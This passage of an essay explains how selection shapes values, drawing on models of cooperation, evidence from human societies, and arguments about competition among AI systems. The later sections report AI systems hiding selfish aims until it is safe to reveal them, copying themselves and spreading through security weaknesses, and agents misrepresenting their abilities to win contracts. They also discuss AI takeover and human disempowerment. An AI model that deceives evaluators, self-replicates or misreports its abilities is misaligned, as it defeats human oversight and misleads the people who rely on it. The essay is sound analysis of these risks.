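r·b > c

Here c is what the helper loses and b is what the recipient gains, both counted in surviving offspring. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's trait. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If a woman has one fewer child so that her brother can raise three more, the trait spreads, because half of three is more than one. For a cousin, the same sacrifice would have to produce more than eight extra children. For two uploads with the same original, r would be 1, so selection would favour any help from which the recipient gained more than the helper lost.

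Unrelated agents can also gain by helping each other if they keep meeting. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two partners each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, use a version in which each partner gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 7 and the other partner 2. In a single meeting, each partner gets more by cheating, whatever the other does.

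Now suppose that after each meeting there is a 90% chance that the same two agents meet again, so they can expect ten meetings. A "reciprocator" cooperates until its partner cheats, and never does so again with that partner. Two reciprocators earn 50 each on average. A cheat paired with a reciprocator earns 7 once and then 3 at each later meeting, or 34 on average, so cheats cannot spread where reciprocators are common. The chance of meeting again works like a discount factor, so patience makes cooperation easier to sustain. With these payoffs, that chance has to be at least 50% for cooperation to last.

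But cheats are just as secure where they are common. A lone reciprocator among them earns 29 while each cheat earns 30, because the reciprocator loses 1 at the first meeting. Reciprocators can spread among cheats only if more than about 5% of their pairings are with one another.

Reciprocity also works poorly in large groups, where an agent that stops cooperating to punish one cheat hurts everyone else too. Henrich and Boyd (2001) think it is unlikely to sustain cooperation among more than about ten people.

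Competition between groups may also explain cooperation. Imagine two villages of 100 people, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20, where everyone else cheats. In the first village, each cooperator leaves 2 successors and each cheat leaves 2.2. In the second, each cooperator leaves 1 and each cheat leaves 1.2. The cooperators' share falls in both villages, from 80% to 78% and from 20% to 17%. Yet across the two villages it rises from 50% to 56%, because the more cooperative village grows to 204 people and the other only to 116.

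That gain is temporary if the villages stay sealed, because cheats keep spreading inside each one. It lasts only if cooperators keep regrouping with other cooperators, or if cooperative villages keep replacing the rest. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, notes that altruism in biological models depends on selection between groups, which is rarely feasible. Such selection may work better on customs than on genes, because newcomers often adopt the habits of the village they join, which keeps villages different from one another.

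### Between selfishness and morality

These models show which behaviour spreads. Alger and Weibull ask which preferences spread when agents do what they most prefer and the resulting payoffs determine how fast each type grows. They assume that agents cannot see each other's preferences but may meet their own type more often than by chance. Their "index of assortativity", σ, is the probability that an agent of a very rare new type meets another of the same type. It is 0 when agents meet at random and 1/2 when they interact only with siblings.

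Under these conditions, they find that selection favours agents that maximise

u(x, y) = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x)

Here x is the agent's own strategy, y is its partner's, and π(x, y) is the agent's payoff. The second term, π(x, x), is the payoff the agent would get if its partner also played x. The weight κ is the "degree of morality". An agent with κ = 0 is purely selfish, while one with κ = 1 follows a version of Immanuel Kant's rule to act only as one could want everybody to act. The stable degree of morality equals σ.

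In a single round of the dilemma above, agents with a degree of morality below 1/4 always cheat, and those above 2/3 always cooperate. Agents at 1/2 cooperate two-thirds of the time. If a whole population cooperates at that rate and σ is 1/2, each member earns about 4.56. A rare newcomer that always cheats earns 5.67 from the residents but only 3 from its own kind, for an average of 4.33. A rare newcomer that always cooperates earns 4 from the residents and 5 from its own kind, for an average of 4.5. Both earn less than the residents, whose behaviour is already the best a rare newcomer could adopt.

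How much morality the model predicts depends on how people find their partners. Alger and Weibull imagine business students who form half their partnerships with classmates, in classes of 100. If a new ethics course influences 40 students in one class, σ is about 0.2, which would be too low to produce any cooperation in the dilemma above. The same person could be fairly moral within the family and selfish in an anonymous market. If people can recognise one another's group, the model predicts some morality within groups and none between them.

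Moral agents in this sense are not always pleasant to deal with. Suppose two people meet at a narrow doorway. If one pushes through and the other gives way, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1, but if both push or both wait, they get nothing. In a country where everyone pushes, a selfish visitor always gives way. The locals would rather meet this visitor than a fully moral one, who pushes half the time because that would be best if everyone did it.

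*Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) gives a counterexample to the theorem as published and a way to repair it. It also shows that the moral type can lose its stability once the model allows equilibria in which agents randomise. Any stable preference then produces the same behaviour as ordinary altruism, in which an agent adds its partner's payoff, weighted by σ, to its own. In the dilemma above, an altruist with a weight of 1/2 also cooperates two-thirds of the time, so selection there could not favour one motive over the other.

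The theory fits human evolution only loosely. Akdeniz and colleagues call the evidence from comparing species "mixed at best". Humans are not unusual in how often they meet genetic relatives, and their morality extends to unrelated people. They are also better than other animals at working out what others want, whereas the theory assumes that preferences are hidden.

### When others can see what an agent wants

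Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied agents who meet at random and found that the stable outcomes depend on whether agents can see each other's preferences. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could get a higher payoff by changing only their own behaviour. In the dilemma, that means everyone cheats. If preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give the population higher average fitness.

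A newcomer that cooperates only with partners who visibly share its preferences earns 5 from its own kind and 3 from cheats. Cheats earn 3 from everyone, so the newcomer spreads. When preferences are hidden, the newcomer cannot identify its own kind, and it earns 2 instead of 3 each time it cooperates with a cheat.

Seeing a partner's preferences even occasionally can be enough to undermine an inefficient equilibrium, because a newcomer loses nothing by cheating until it has proof of those preferences. But the signals must be reliable. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that if each signal is almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria (those in which anyone who departed alone would do worse) stay stable, however often the signals arrive. A newcomer that trusted such signals would cooperate with cheats about half the time.

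Cheats also have a reason to fake the signal, since a cheat that passed for a cooperator would earn 7. Alger and Weibull's model excludes mimicry. If agents could imitate any outward sign of goodwill, visible preferences would be little better than hidden ones.

### Why there may be no fittest type

In the cases so far, one type has had the advantage once the conditions were fixed. This may not hold when a type's fitness depends on how common it is. The best-known example comes from a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price.

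In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals compete for a prize worth 2. Hawks fight for it. Doves share it with other Doves but give it up to a Hawk. When two Hawks fight, one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury worth −4, so each gets −1 on average. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets 2 and the Dove gets 0, while two Doves get 1 each.

| Share of Hawks | Hawk's average payoff | Dove's average payoff |
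|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | −1 | 0 |

Hawks spread while they are rare and decline once they make up more than half of the population, so the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves. Neither type is fitter in general. Selection has not made the animals better off, since their average payoff is 0.5 and would be 1 if they were all Doves. Assortment changes the balance. In Alger and Weibull's model, a degree of morality of 1/2 cuts the share of Hawk behaviour from one-half to one-sixth and raises the average payoff to about 0.94.

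With more types, the mix may never settle. Suppose raiders beat traders, traders beat fortress-builders because they spend nothing on walls, and fortress-builders beat raiders, whose attacks fail. Each type gains 1 when it meets the type it beats and loses 1 when it meets the type that beats it. If 60% of agents are raiders, 30% traders and 10% fortress-builders, raiders average +0.2, traders −0.5 and fortress-builders +0.3, so the rarest type grows fastest. Once fortress-builders are common, traders will do well again, and once traders are common, raiders will.

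In the simplest models, this cycle can continue indefinitely. In a finite population, however, chance may eliminate one type while it is rare. If the fortress-builders disappear, nothing beats the raiders any more, and selection favours them until the traders are gone too. Which type wins therefore depends on which type is first lost by chance.

This is a serious problem for the conclusion that the fittest values will dominate. Premise 5 requires the ranking of values by long-run growth to stay the same, but in the cycle the ranking keeps changing even though nothing outside the competitors changes. Selection is strong throughout, but it doesn't permanently favour any of the competing values.

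But these types may share many values even though their tactics differ. Raiders, traders and fortress-builders might all be patient because impatient members of each type died out. Agents that can plan could also switch from raiding to building walls without changing what they want. Frequency dependence therefore makes a single winning strategy unlikely, but it protects a variety of values only where values and strategies are hard to separate.

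### Norms that punishment keeps in place

A population can also have many possible outcomes, each stable once established. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that punishment can stabilise almost any norm.

Suppose a rule costs each of 20 villagers 1 a year to follow, and anyone who breaks it is fined 0.5 by each of the other 19. A rule-breaker then saves 1 and loses 9.5. As long as the others enforce the rule, the calculation is the same whether it requires villagers to clear the drainage ditches or to burn part of the harvest.

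It is hard to explain why villagers would punish rule-breakers when punishing leaves them worse off. As Henrich and Boyd point out, everyone benefits from the punishment, including those who follow the rule but leave the punishing to their neighbours. Even if punishers gain more than they lose by punishing, punishment cannot become more than modestly common. One solution is for villagers also to punish anyone who fails to punish. Enforcing the rule is then worthwhile for each of them, even if the rule is harmful. Gintis similarly finds that a stable equilibrium can support altruism, but also norms that leave both individuals and their group worse off.

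In such cases, history determines which norm a group has, and selection within the group then keeps it in place. Competition between groups could still favour useful norms, since villages that burn their grain should grow more slowly than villages that dig ditches. But this works only while groups have different norms. If one harmful norm spread to the whole world, no group with a better norm would be left to outcompete the others.

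### Millidge's case for recognisable values

Millidge draws on much of this theory to argue that competition among AI systems might produce values humans would recognise. In his talk, he distinguishes "AI monotheism", in which one system gains all the power, from "AI polytheism", in which perhaps trillions compete. He thinks people have paid too little attention to the second.

His first counterexample to Alexander's bleak conclusion is plankton, and he gives several reasons why no super-organism has replaced them and every other species. Improving at one thing usually brings diminishing returns. Energy spent on one ability is not available for another, so organisms specialise. Every successful species also creates openings for others that feed on it or live off what it leaves. He compares frequency-dependent selection to politics, where rivals band together against whoever is about to take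 over.

Millidge's more important example is humanity, which evolved under harsh competition and is capable of love and friendship. He concludes that a theory implying that such competition destroys everything of value must be wrong somewhere.

He explains human drives as solutions to problems that recur wherever agents live together. Affection supports mutual help, because an animal with friends has someone to turn to in trouble. Play and curiosity make a learner explore. Anger leads people to punish those who break agreements. He even defends envy, arguing that it discourages the large differences in power that would let one agent ignore the rest. Many other mammals seem to have similar drives, which suggests they are not peculiar to humans.

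In his account, abstract values such as justice, duty and charity also arise because societies need to teach each generation how to cooperate, so they turn the lessons into principles that people can learn. He treats liberalism and democracy as such social technologies, which let people who disagree work together. Societies of AI systems might invent something similar. Today's language models already understand such principles well, because they learned from human writing about them.

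The human example shows that harsh competition can produce kindness, but it is weaker evidence about how often that happens. Any evolved species that can judge its own values would probably approve of many of them, so humans would probably find something good in their history whatever values it had produced.

Slack means the spare resources that let an agent do something other than compete. Alexander counts it among the things that protect values, but Millidge replies that it mostly produces drift. There are far more ways to move away from an optimum than towards one, so a population under weak selection loses fitness and ends up with strange traits that nobody wanted.

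That describes genes well, because mutations are random, but it is less convincing for agents with foresight. The hospital trust that spends 1% of its wealth on today's patients is deliberately using its slack for something it values. Drift becomes the main danger only over many generations, and only if successors do not reliably inherit their predecessors' values.

### What cooperative values depend on

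Millidge expects cooperative values to evolve only under certain conditions, and he lists six in his talk. Agents need roughly equal power, so that coalitions can restrain any one of them. They must be able to gain from working together. Cheating must be possible, because many human values exist to prevent it. Agents must remember one another and have reputations, and they need to communicate well. Finally, their ability to calculate must be limited.

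The last condition is the least obvious. In his view, a rule such as "do not steal" summarises a long calculation, in which theft usually provokes retaliation. People follow the rule because they cannot work out every case. A mind that could do so would not need the rule, and might cooperate nearly all the time while still calculating when to stop.

AI systems might not meet several of these conditions. One might become far more powerful than the others, although a system stronger than any single rival could still be much weaker than all of them together. Systems that each had a single goal, such as making paperclips or staplers, would have less to trade than humans, who want many things. If systems could read one another's minds, cheating might become impossible. Cooperation would then be easy, but the values that exist to protect it could fade.

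Mind-reading could also have the opposite effect. In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, a cooperative type can find its own kind and spread because preferences are visible. Agents might therefore prefer partners who are sincerely loyal, as long as loyalty is harder to fake than to have. But if they can inspect and enforce every act, they have no reason to care about a partner's motives.

On balance, Millidge thinks AI systems may cooperate much more than humans do. They could exchange thoughts directly, remember every betrayal and merge with one another. He points out that a pharaoh could not build a world empire partly because generals wanted to take his place and officials kept taxes for themselves. An AI could use copies of itself in place of generals and officials. Without these coordination problems, minds might combine into much larger ones, as single cells once combined into animals.

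Cooperation could in this way end decentralised competition. Millidge accepts that everything might eventually join one "super-mind", and that a singleton would be hard to leave once it existed. He expects the super-mind's values to be broader than those of an AI that seized power, because it would have to offer its members something they wanted. According to one reply published with the talk, the members need not share values. A stapler-maker with 1% of the bargaining power could join a mind that weighted staplers at 1% and paperclips at 99%, and both sides might be better off.

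Signal delay limits how far such a mind could extend. A signal would take minutes to cross a mind that filled a structure around a star, and years to reach the nearest star, so distant parts would have to think for themselves. Millidge therefore expects successor fidelity to determine how large a realm with consistent values can become. Parts that began to reproduce for their own benefit would resemble a cancer.

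### Cooperation as a means, and friendship for its own sake

Several replies to the talk accept that competition can produce cooperation but doubt that this cooperation would preserve what people care about. One argues that evolution could have solved the same problems with many other sets of drives. Tool-using animals might have social instincts as different from human ones as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

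The most substantial reply distinguishes two ways of valuing friendship. Some agents care about a friend for the friend's own sake. Others are friendly because it helps them get something else. It matters little whether they work this out each time or follow a habit, because people easily drop habits of this kind. Someone who has used one sort of calendar for five years will switch when a better one appears. Agents who cooperate only as a means will likewise turn on their allies once cooperation stops helping them.

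In the repeated dilemma, two reciprocators can expect to earn 50 each, so a friend and a calculating partner both keep cooperating. They behave differently if they get a single chance to rob the other player of 60 and disappear: the calculating partner takes it and the friend does not. If nobody can tell the two types apart beforehand, selection favours the calculating partner. If others can tell, they may refuse to cooperate with the calculating partner in the first place, and real friendship can be the fitter trait.

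This also limits what strategy-stealing can preserve. An agent with any final goal can act like a good friend as long as doing so serves that goal. A world of such agents might look warm and peaceful for a very long time without containing any friendship of the kind the reply is meant to save.

Another objection is that cooperation may leave people out. Machines could trust one another, build reputations and form alliances without extending any of this to humans, or even to machines capable of experience. On this view, they would be like corporations, which make agreements and have reputations, although a world that contained only corporations would be dead. A further reply is that human kindness evolved among people of similar power, and that humans' treatment of other species is not encouraging.

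The same problem appears in the models. Reciprocity protects a partner because that partner can stop cooperating. Exploiting someone who has no way to refuse earns 7 at every meeting, or 70 over ten, compared with 50 from treating them fairly. Hamilton's rule gives no reason to help an unrelated stranger, and Alger and Weibull's model predicts no morality towards a group that people can recognise as separate from their own.

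Millidge mostly agreed with a reader who argued that neither slack nor competition systematically produces goodness, but he maintained that competition can produce it in some circumstances and did so in human evolution. He still thinks cooperation may be a fairly large attractor, an outcome that many different starting points lead to. But he accepts that this cooperation might not include humans or match the values people now think of as good.

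In response to this weakness, he offers two preliminary suggestions for humans. People could connect their brains directly to computers to take part in a society of fast-thinking machines, but reciprocity would protect them only if they contributed something the machines could not get more easily elsewhere. They could also try to ensure that most AI systems care about humans from the start, even if the systems differ in other ways, so that these could unite against the few that do not. Humans would not need to be useful under the second plan, but the systems' concern for them would have to survive selection and copying.

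## Evidence from human societies and from groups of AI agents

Punishment can keep almost any norm in place within a group, so useful norms may need competition between groups to spread. Anthropologists have recorded such competition in New Guinea, and their records allow a rough estimate of how fast it spreads norms.

### Clans that died out

Cultural group selection is the idea that customs useful to a group spread because groups that have them outlast groups that don't. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used ethnographers' records to test whether groups die out often enough for this to happen. The complexity scientist Peter Turchin summarises their results in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, a people known for frequent wars, 18% of clans died out in each 25-year generation. Across several New Guinean peoples, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median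 of 16.7%. A clan usually died out after it lost a war to a neighbour and most of its members scattered to other clans where they had relatives.

These rates limit how fast selection between clans could spread a custom. Suppose that only clans without the custom died out, and that the surviving clans of each kind filled the gaps in proportion to their numbers. At the median rate, the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it would rise by 20% per generation, and the custom would take 24 generations, or about 600 years, to spread from 10% of clans to 90%. At the lowest rate in the data it would take about 6,800 years, and at the highest about 300. No real custom protects a clan completely, and one that halved the median risk would take about 1,150 years.

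Selection this slow could have shaped customs that stayed useful for a thousand years, such as rules for settling feuds, but it cannot explain changes that happen within a lifetime. The estimate also assumes that refugees take up the customs of the clans that shelter them. If they kept their old customs, a defeated clan's customs would spread even though the clan was destroyed.

Clans of the same people also share most of their culture, so selection between them has little variation to act on. Turchin points out that whole peoples seldom disappeared in New Guinea, which still has more than 1,000 languages. Neighbouring clans fought constantly, but mountains and thick forest kept different peoples apart.

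### War and the spread of large states

The Eurasian steppe is the opposite case. Speakers of Iranian languages spread across thousands of kilometres of open grassland, followed by Turkic and Mongolic nomads and then Russians. Nearly everyone there now speaks one of these groups' languages or a descendant of one.

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) tested whether war between societies could explain where large states arose, by simulating farming societies on a map of Africa, Europe and Asia. A large society needs institutions that stop it from splitting up, and these take effort to maintain. In the model, these institutions spread where war is intense, because societies that have them defeat those that don't. War intensifies as chariots and cavalry arrive, and rugged land makes conquest harder.

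The researchers compared the simulation with the large states that existed between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. Turchin reports in *Can Math Explain History?* that the model accounted for two-thirds of the variation, but only 16% without the spread of military technology. Much of the fit therefore depends on mounted warfare. The researchers introduced it in farming areas at the edge of the steppe, and it then spread from neighbour to neighbour in the simulation.

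A later statistical study of 3,000 years of history points the same way. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, found that large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and where the steppe was closer. The land's potential for farming made no difference. But distance from the steppe is only a stand-in for war, and trade routes across the steppe could have produced the same pattern.

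New Guinea is the usual objection to Turchin's theory. Its people have farmed for almost as long as those of the Fertile Crescent, and one anthropologist estimated that 35% of Mae Enga men died in war, yet no large states formed. Turchin answers that the groups fighting each other were too small. This answer has some independent support, because rugged land already limits conquest in the 2013 model, but other explanations also fit. Readers of his essay suggested that the island's population was too small, or that root crops are harder to tax than stored grain.

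In *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca*, Gomila reports that field evidence from these two regions, where many ethnic groups live side by side, failed to support two of the central predictions of the broader theory of cultural group selection.

Even if war did spread large states, it spread institutions, which people can live under without changing their values. For example, an empire can tax people who still worship their own gods. Conquest sometimes replaces a people's values along with its rulers, but the model's fit to a map of states cannot show how often.

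### Large families and children who stay

Strict religious groups are a better test of selection on values, because the parents who have the most children also teach them why large families are good. The Amish, Christians who travel by horse and buggy and limit their use of technology, are among the best documented. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) gives their North American population as 421,200, up 32% from 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults. Few outsiders convert. The radio station WYSU (2024) reported higher figures from an expert at the same college, with six or seven children per family and almost 90% staying.

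The college says the population doubles about every 20 years. Its estimates imply a doubling time of 22 years at the average growth rate since 2017, and 28 years at the past year's rate. Growth may be slowing, though a single year's estimate is weak evidence.

With five children per Amish couple and 15% of them leaving, each couple has 4.25 children who stay, so the community more than doubles every generation. If other Americans have 1.6 children per couple, which is close to recent birth rates, the Amish share of the population grows as long as fewer than about two-thirds of Amish children leave. By this measure, selection for Amish values is very strong, and parents pass those values to their children reliably enough for selection to work.

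Amish population growth has so far had little effect on the United States as a whole, and about one American in 800 is Amish. If the rest of the population stayed the same size and the Amish kept doubling every 22 years, they would match it in size in a little over two centuries. At the past year's growth rate, they would take about 270 years. Either would be much faster than a custom spreading through clan warfare at the median rate.

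A projection like this assumes that the community can grow a thousandfold without changing. The college lists cheap farmland and jobs outside farming among the reasons Amish families start new settlements, 43 of which appeared in the past year. If land becomes scarce, more Amish will have to do other work. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* cites a study of people who speak Pennsylvania Dutch, the language of most Amish. The study found no sign that speakers who farmed and had no phone limited their births at any age, but modest evidence that speakers in general did so from their late thirties. Growth could therefore push the Amish towards a way of life in which they have fewer children.

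The same article reports that the share of Amish children who stay has risen over the past hundred years. Selection may be part of the reason. Children who dislike Amish life leave and raise their families elsewhere, so each generation descends from people who were content to stay. But the outside world has become stranger to a child who grows up without cars or television, which could make leaving harder whatever the child's temperament.

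Choosing the Amish as an example also introduces selection bias, because they attract attention for having grown. The Shakers, another strict Christian community, were celibate and have almost disappeared, so strictness by itself does not make a faith spread.

### When people copy one another

Most people learn their values from others as well as their parents. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's objection to treating culture as a process of natural selection. He argues that people combine what they learn from many members of their community with what they find out for themselves. A custom then can't be clearly traced to one person, and no single person's success does much to spread it.

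Copying can also be far faster than replacement. If 5% of the clans that still lacked a useful custom adopted it each year, it would spread from 10% of clans to 90% in about 43 years, compared with 600 years through extinction at the median rate. Imitation speeds selection up when people copy whoever is doing well, but when they copy whoever is famous or amusing, it can spread values that leave their holders with fewer resources and fewer children.

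People can copy only what they can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of gangs of lobster fishers who work neighbouring waters. Other gangs can tell from a boat's antenna that its owner uses a radio, and imitate that, but they can't see whether a gang keeps good accounts. Good bookkeeping might still spread, but only if gangs without it tend to fail.

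Outsiders cannot observe people's values directly, but the people who hold them can explain them, and many religions and political movements work hard to do so. A persuasive value may therefore spread well even if it doesn't make its holders richer or lead them to have more children. In the long run, it can keep spreading this way only if there are people left to persuade. Celibate orders, for example, recruit from other people's families. The supply of recruits would shrink if families whose children resist persuasion came to make up most of the population.

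### Has selection on modern culture weakened?

In recent essays, Hanson argues that modern culture is drifting because selection no longer keeps it adaptive. For most of history, the world had many thousands of small peasant cultures, and one that adopted harmful norms risked famine or conquest. Trade, schooling and mass media have since drawn much of the world towards a shared culture, so selection has fewer alternatives to act on. Wealth and peace let societies survive despite harmful norms, and norms now change faster. Hanson treats falling birth rates as the clearest sign of this problem, and expects insular groups with large families to replace the dominant culture if it cannot correct itself.

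Hanson's "cultural drift" is broader than random drift. Activists and fashions can push a culture in one direction for decades, and he worries that nothing ensures that this direction is healthy. In the Price equation, such changes belong to the transmission term. He claims that this term has grown while the covariance between values and fitness has shrunk.

The New Guinea figures support part of Hanson's argument. If a very useful custom took centuries to spread when one clan in six died out every generation, selection must be even weaker between today's societies, which almost never die out. But the figures also raise a problem for Hanson, because selection as slow as New Guinea's may never have been strong enough to correct harmful changes as they arose. If so, older cultures stayed adaptive for some other reason, such as people noticing what worked and copying it.

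Sterelny raises a more basic objection: if cultures borrow so freely that they have no clear parent cultures, it is hard to say what the rate of selection between them was, or to show that it has fallen. Hanson can reply that researchers have counted clans that died out. This reply is less convincing for whole civilisations, which blend into their neighbours more often than they vanish.

Low birth rates, however, have lasted only a few generations in most countries, and the growth of the Amish suggests that selection is already acting against the values behind them. Contraception lets people's values determine how many children they have, so selection within societies may have become stronger even as selection between societies became weaker.

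### Breeding AI systems or letting them run wild

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet all three conditions for selection and could go through millions of generations within a human lifetime.

Hendrycks expects competition among AI agents to favor selfish ones. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its own agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Competition also pushes companies to remove human checks that slow their systems down. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic systems, less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

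He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. An AI that takes over a person's job often counts as selfish in this sense. This definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfishness, but the result is then weaker evidence that AI systems will seek power over people.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for selection, but note that dog breeding does too. Many breeds are gentle and obedient because people kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. Selection produces ruthless animals when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which ones reproduce. People still decide which AI systems to develop, release and retire, and will probably reject those that show signs of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts with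 a definition of selection that includes breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

They give further reasons to doubt the comparison with wild animals. Companies borrow improvements from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers can redesign a system from scratch instead of making small random changes. Even machines that escaped human control might plan their own development rather than evolve blindly.

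Domesticated AI could still be dangerous on their account. Fighting dogs are domesticated too, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. An AI that understood how people were choosing among systems might also hide its selfishness until it was safe to reveal it. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so its deception cannot explain how selection made it selfish. That is a fair point about natural selection, but an AI might hide its aims for other reasons. Almost any goal gives a system some reason to preserve itself, an argument they acknowledge but leave aside.

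In 2026 the debate turned to how long people will keep control over the breeding of AI systems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that developers' current methods fit the breeder scenario, because people choose the benchmarks and control each round of copying.

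In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can go wrong too. Breeders judge a complex system by how it behaves in tests, and tests can miss a rare but catastrophic failure. The more useful a system is, the harder it may be to control. The paper also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which systems spread by exploiting security weaknesses.

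Natural selection would start only if the copies also varied, passed on their differences and competed for computing power without anyone shutting them down. Müller and colleagues agree that the self-copying seen so far is not a product of evolution, but think it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Both sides believe that uncontrolled evolution among AI systems would be very dangerous. Müller and colleagues argue that the stakes justify acting before anyone knows how close such evolution is, but the size of the stakes is not evidence that it is close.

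### Institutions that no longer need people

Breeders can keep animals gentle only while they want gentle animals. The developers and buyers who select AI systems are mostly firms and governments, which compete with one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these institutions serve human interests partly because they need people, and that competition will lead them to need people less.

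According to the paper, voting and consumer choice are only the visible part of human influence. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on things that people want. By its figures, labour receives about 60% of American output, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States need taxpayers, soldiers and people who obey most laws willingly, which has given rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. If AI did the work, paid the taxes and fought the wars, those reasons would weaken. A government that kept people in these roles for the people's own sake could fall behind one that didn't.

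The paper makes a similar argument about culture. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to lose its means of spreading, which limited the harm it could do. That limit would not apply to an ideology that AI systems could pass on. Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in other companies' systems. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

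If they are right, well-behaved AI systems would not be enough to protect people. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked while competition selected for owners who asked their systems to do less and less for anyone else. But nobody has observed an economy that can do without human labour. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "we have never seen its absence". The history they cite shows that when states needed people, they gave them more. It is weaker evidence that states would take those gains away once they no longer needed people, since voters and courts would still be there to resist.

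*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they share the assumption that technology keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. In one scenario it describes, AI systems come to run society and people never challenge them. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to make it harder by using their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. How far this would go depends on how early people notice what they are losing.

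### Experiments with language models

Populations of AI agents can pass through many generations in a day, so researchers can watch selection on a small scale. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a game about generosity. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and met in pairs for 12 rounds. In each meeting, one agent chose how much to give, and its partner received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. A giver could see what its partner had given in the previous round, and up to two earlier links in the chain of gifts.

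The richer half of the agents survived each game. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. The process ran for ten generations. Each society used one model, and the researchers ran five societies per model.

Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, those of GPT-4o became less generous, and those of Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend. In the best run for each model, the average share that agents gave away rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. When givers could also spend resources to punish their partners, Claude's societies did even better. Gemini's did much worse, because its agents punished in about 14% of meetings and destroyed a great deal of wealth.

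Chance differences early on also mattered. Only three of Claude's five societies became cooperative. Agents in those three gave away between 50% and 54% in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there may be a threshold of initial generosity below which a society inevitably becomes selfish. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern resembles the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which reciprocators can spread only if enough of them meet one another.

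Selection may not have caused all of the change. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and GPT-4o's were often less generous. This may reflect a bias in transmission, which the experiment could not separate from selection. The agents also knew that the best performers would survive, so they could plan for selection.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, removed both problems. They gave arithmetic questions to populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one with an altered copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents did not know the rules of the market, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could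 not plan.

One market fined agents for wrong answers, and the other charged them for each token (piece of text) they wrote. In a third condition with no payments, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random to measure how much the instructions changed without selection.

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
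|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy seems to have risen even without selection, though ten runs were too few to rule out chance. This may have happened because the model that rewrote the instructions tended to make them more thorough. Selection raised accuracy further in the first market, but in the second it overcame any tendency toward thoroughness, and instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" spread.

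Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though nobody rewarded agents for being wrong. Agents that write out their working get more answers right but use more tokens, so selection for using fewer tokens also reduced accuracy. Values could disappear in the same way. If considering who might get hurt made an AI slower, customers who wanted only speed could remove that habit without meaning to. The result also qualifies the comparison with dog breeding, because people who control reproduction may still get traits they never chose.

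Other recent experiments put AI systems under competitive pressure without natural selection between them. Pilgrim and colleagues describe work by El and Zou (2025), who trained models to win an audience's approval and found that harmful behaviour also increased. In a study by Ying and colleagues (2026), agents that bid for contracts rewrote their own instructions as they went along. They began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. Because the systems in both studies changed through training or reflection, the results show what competition rewards but not what a population would become after many generations.

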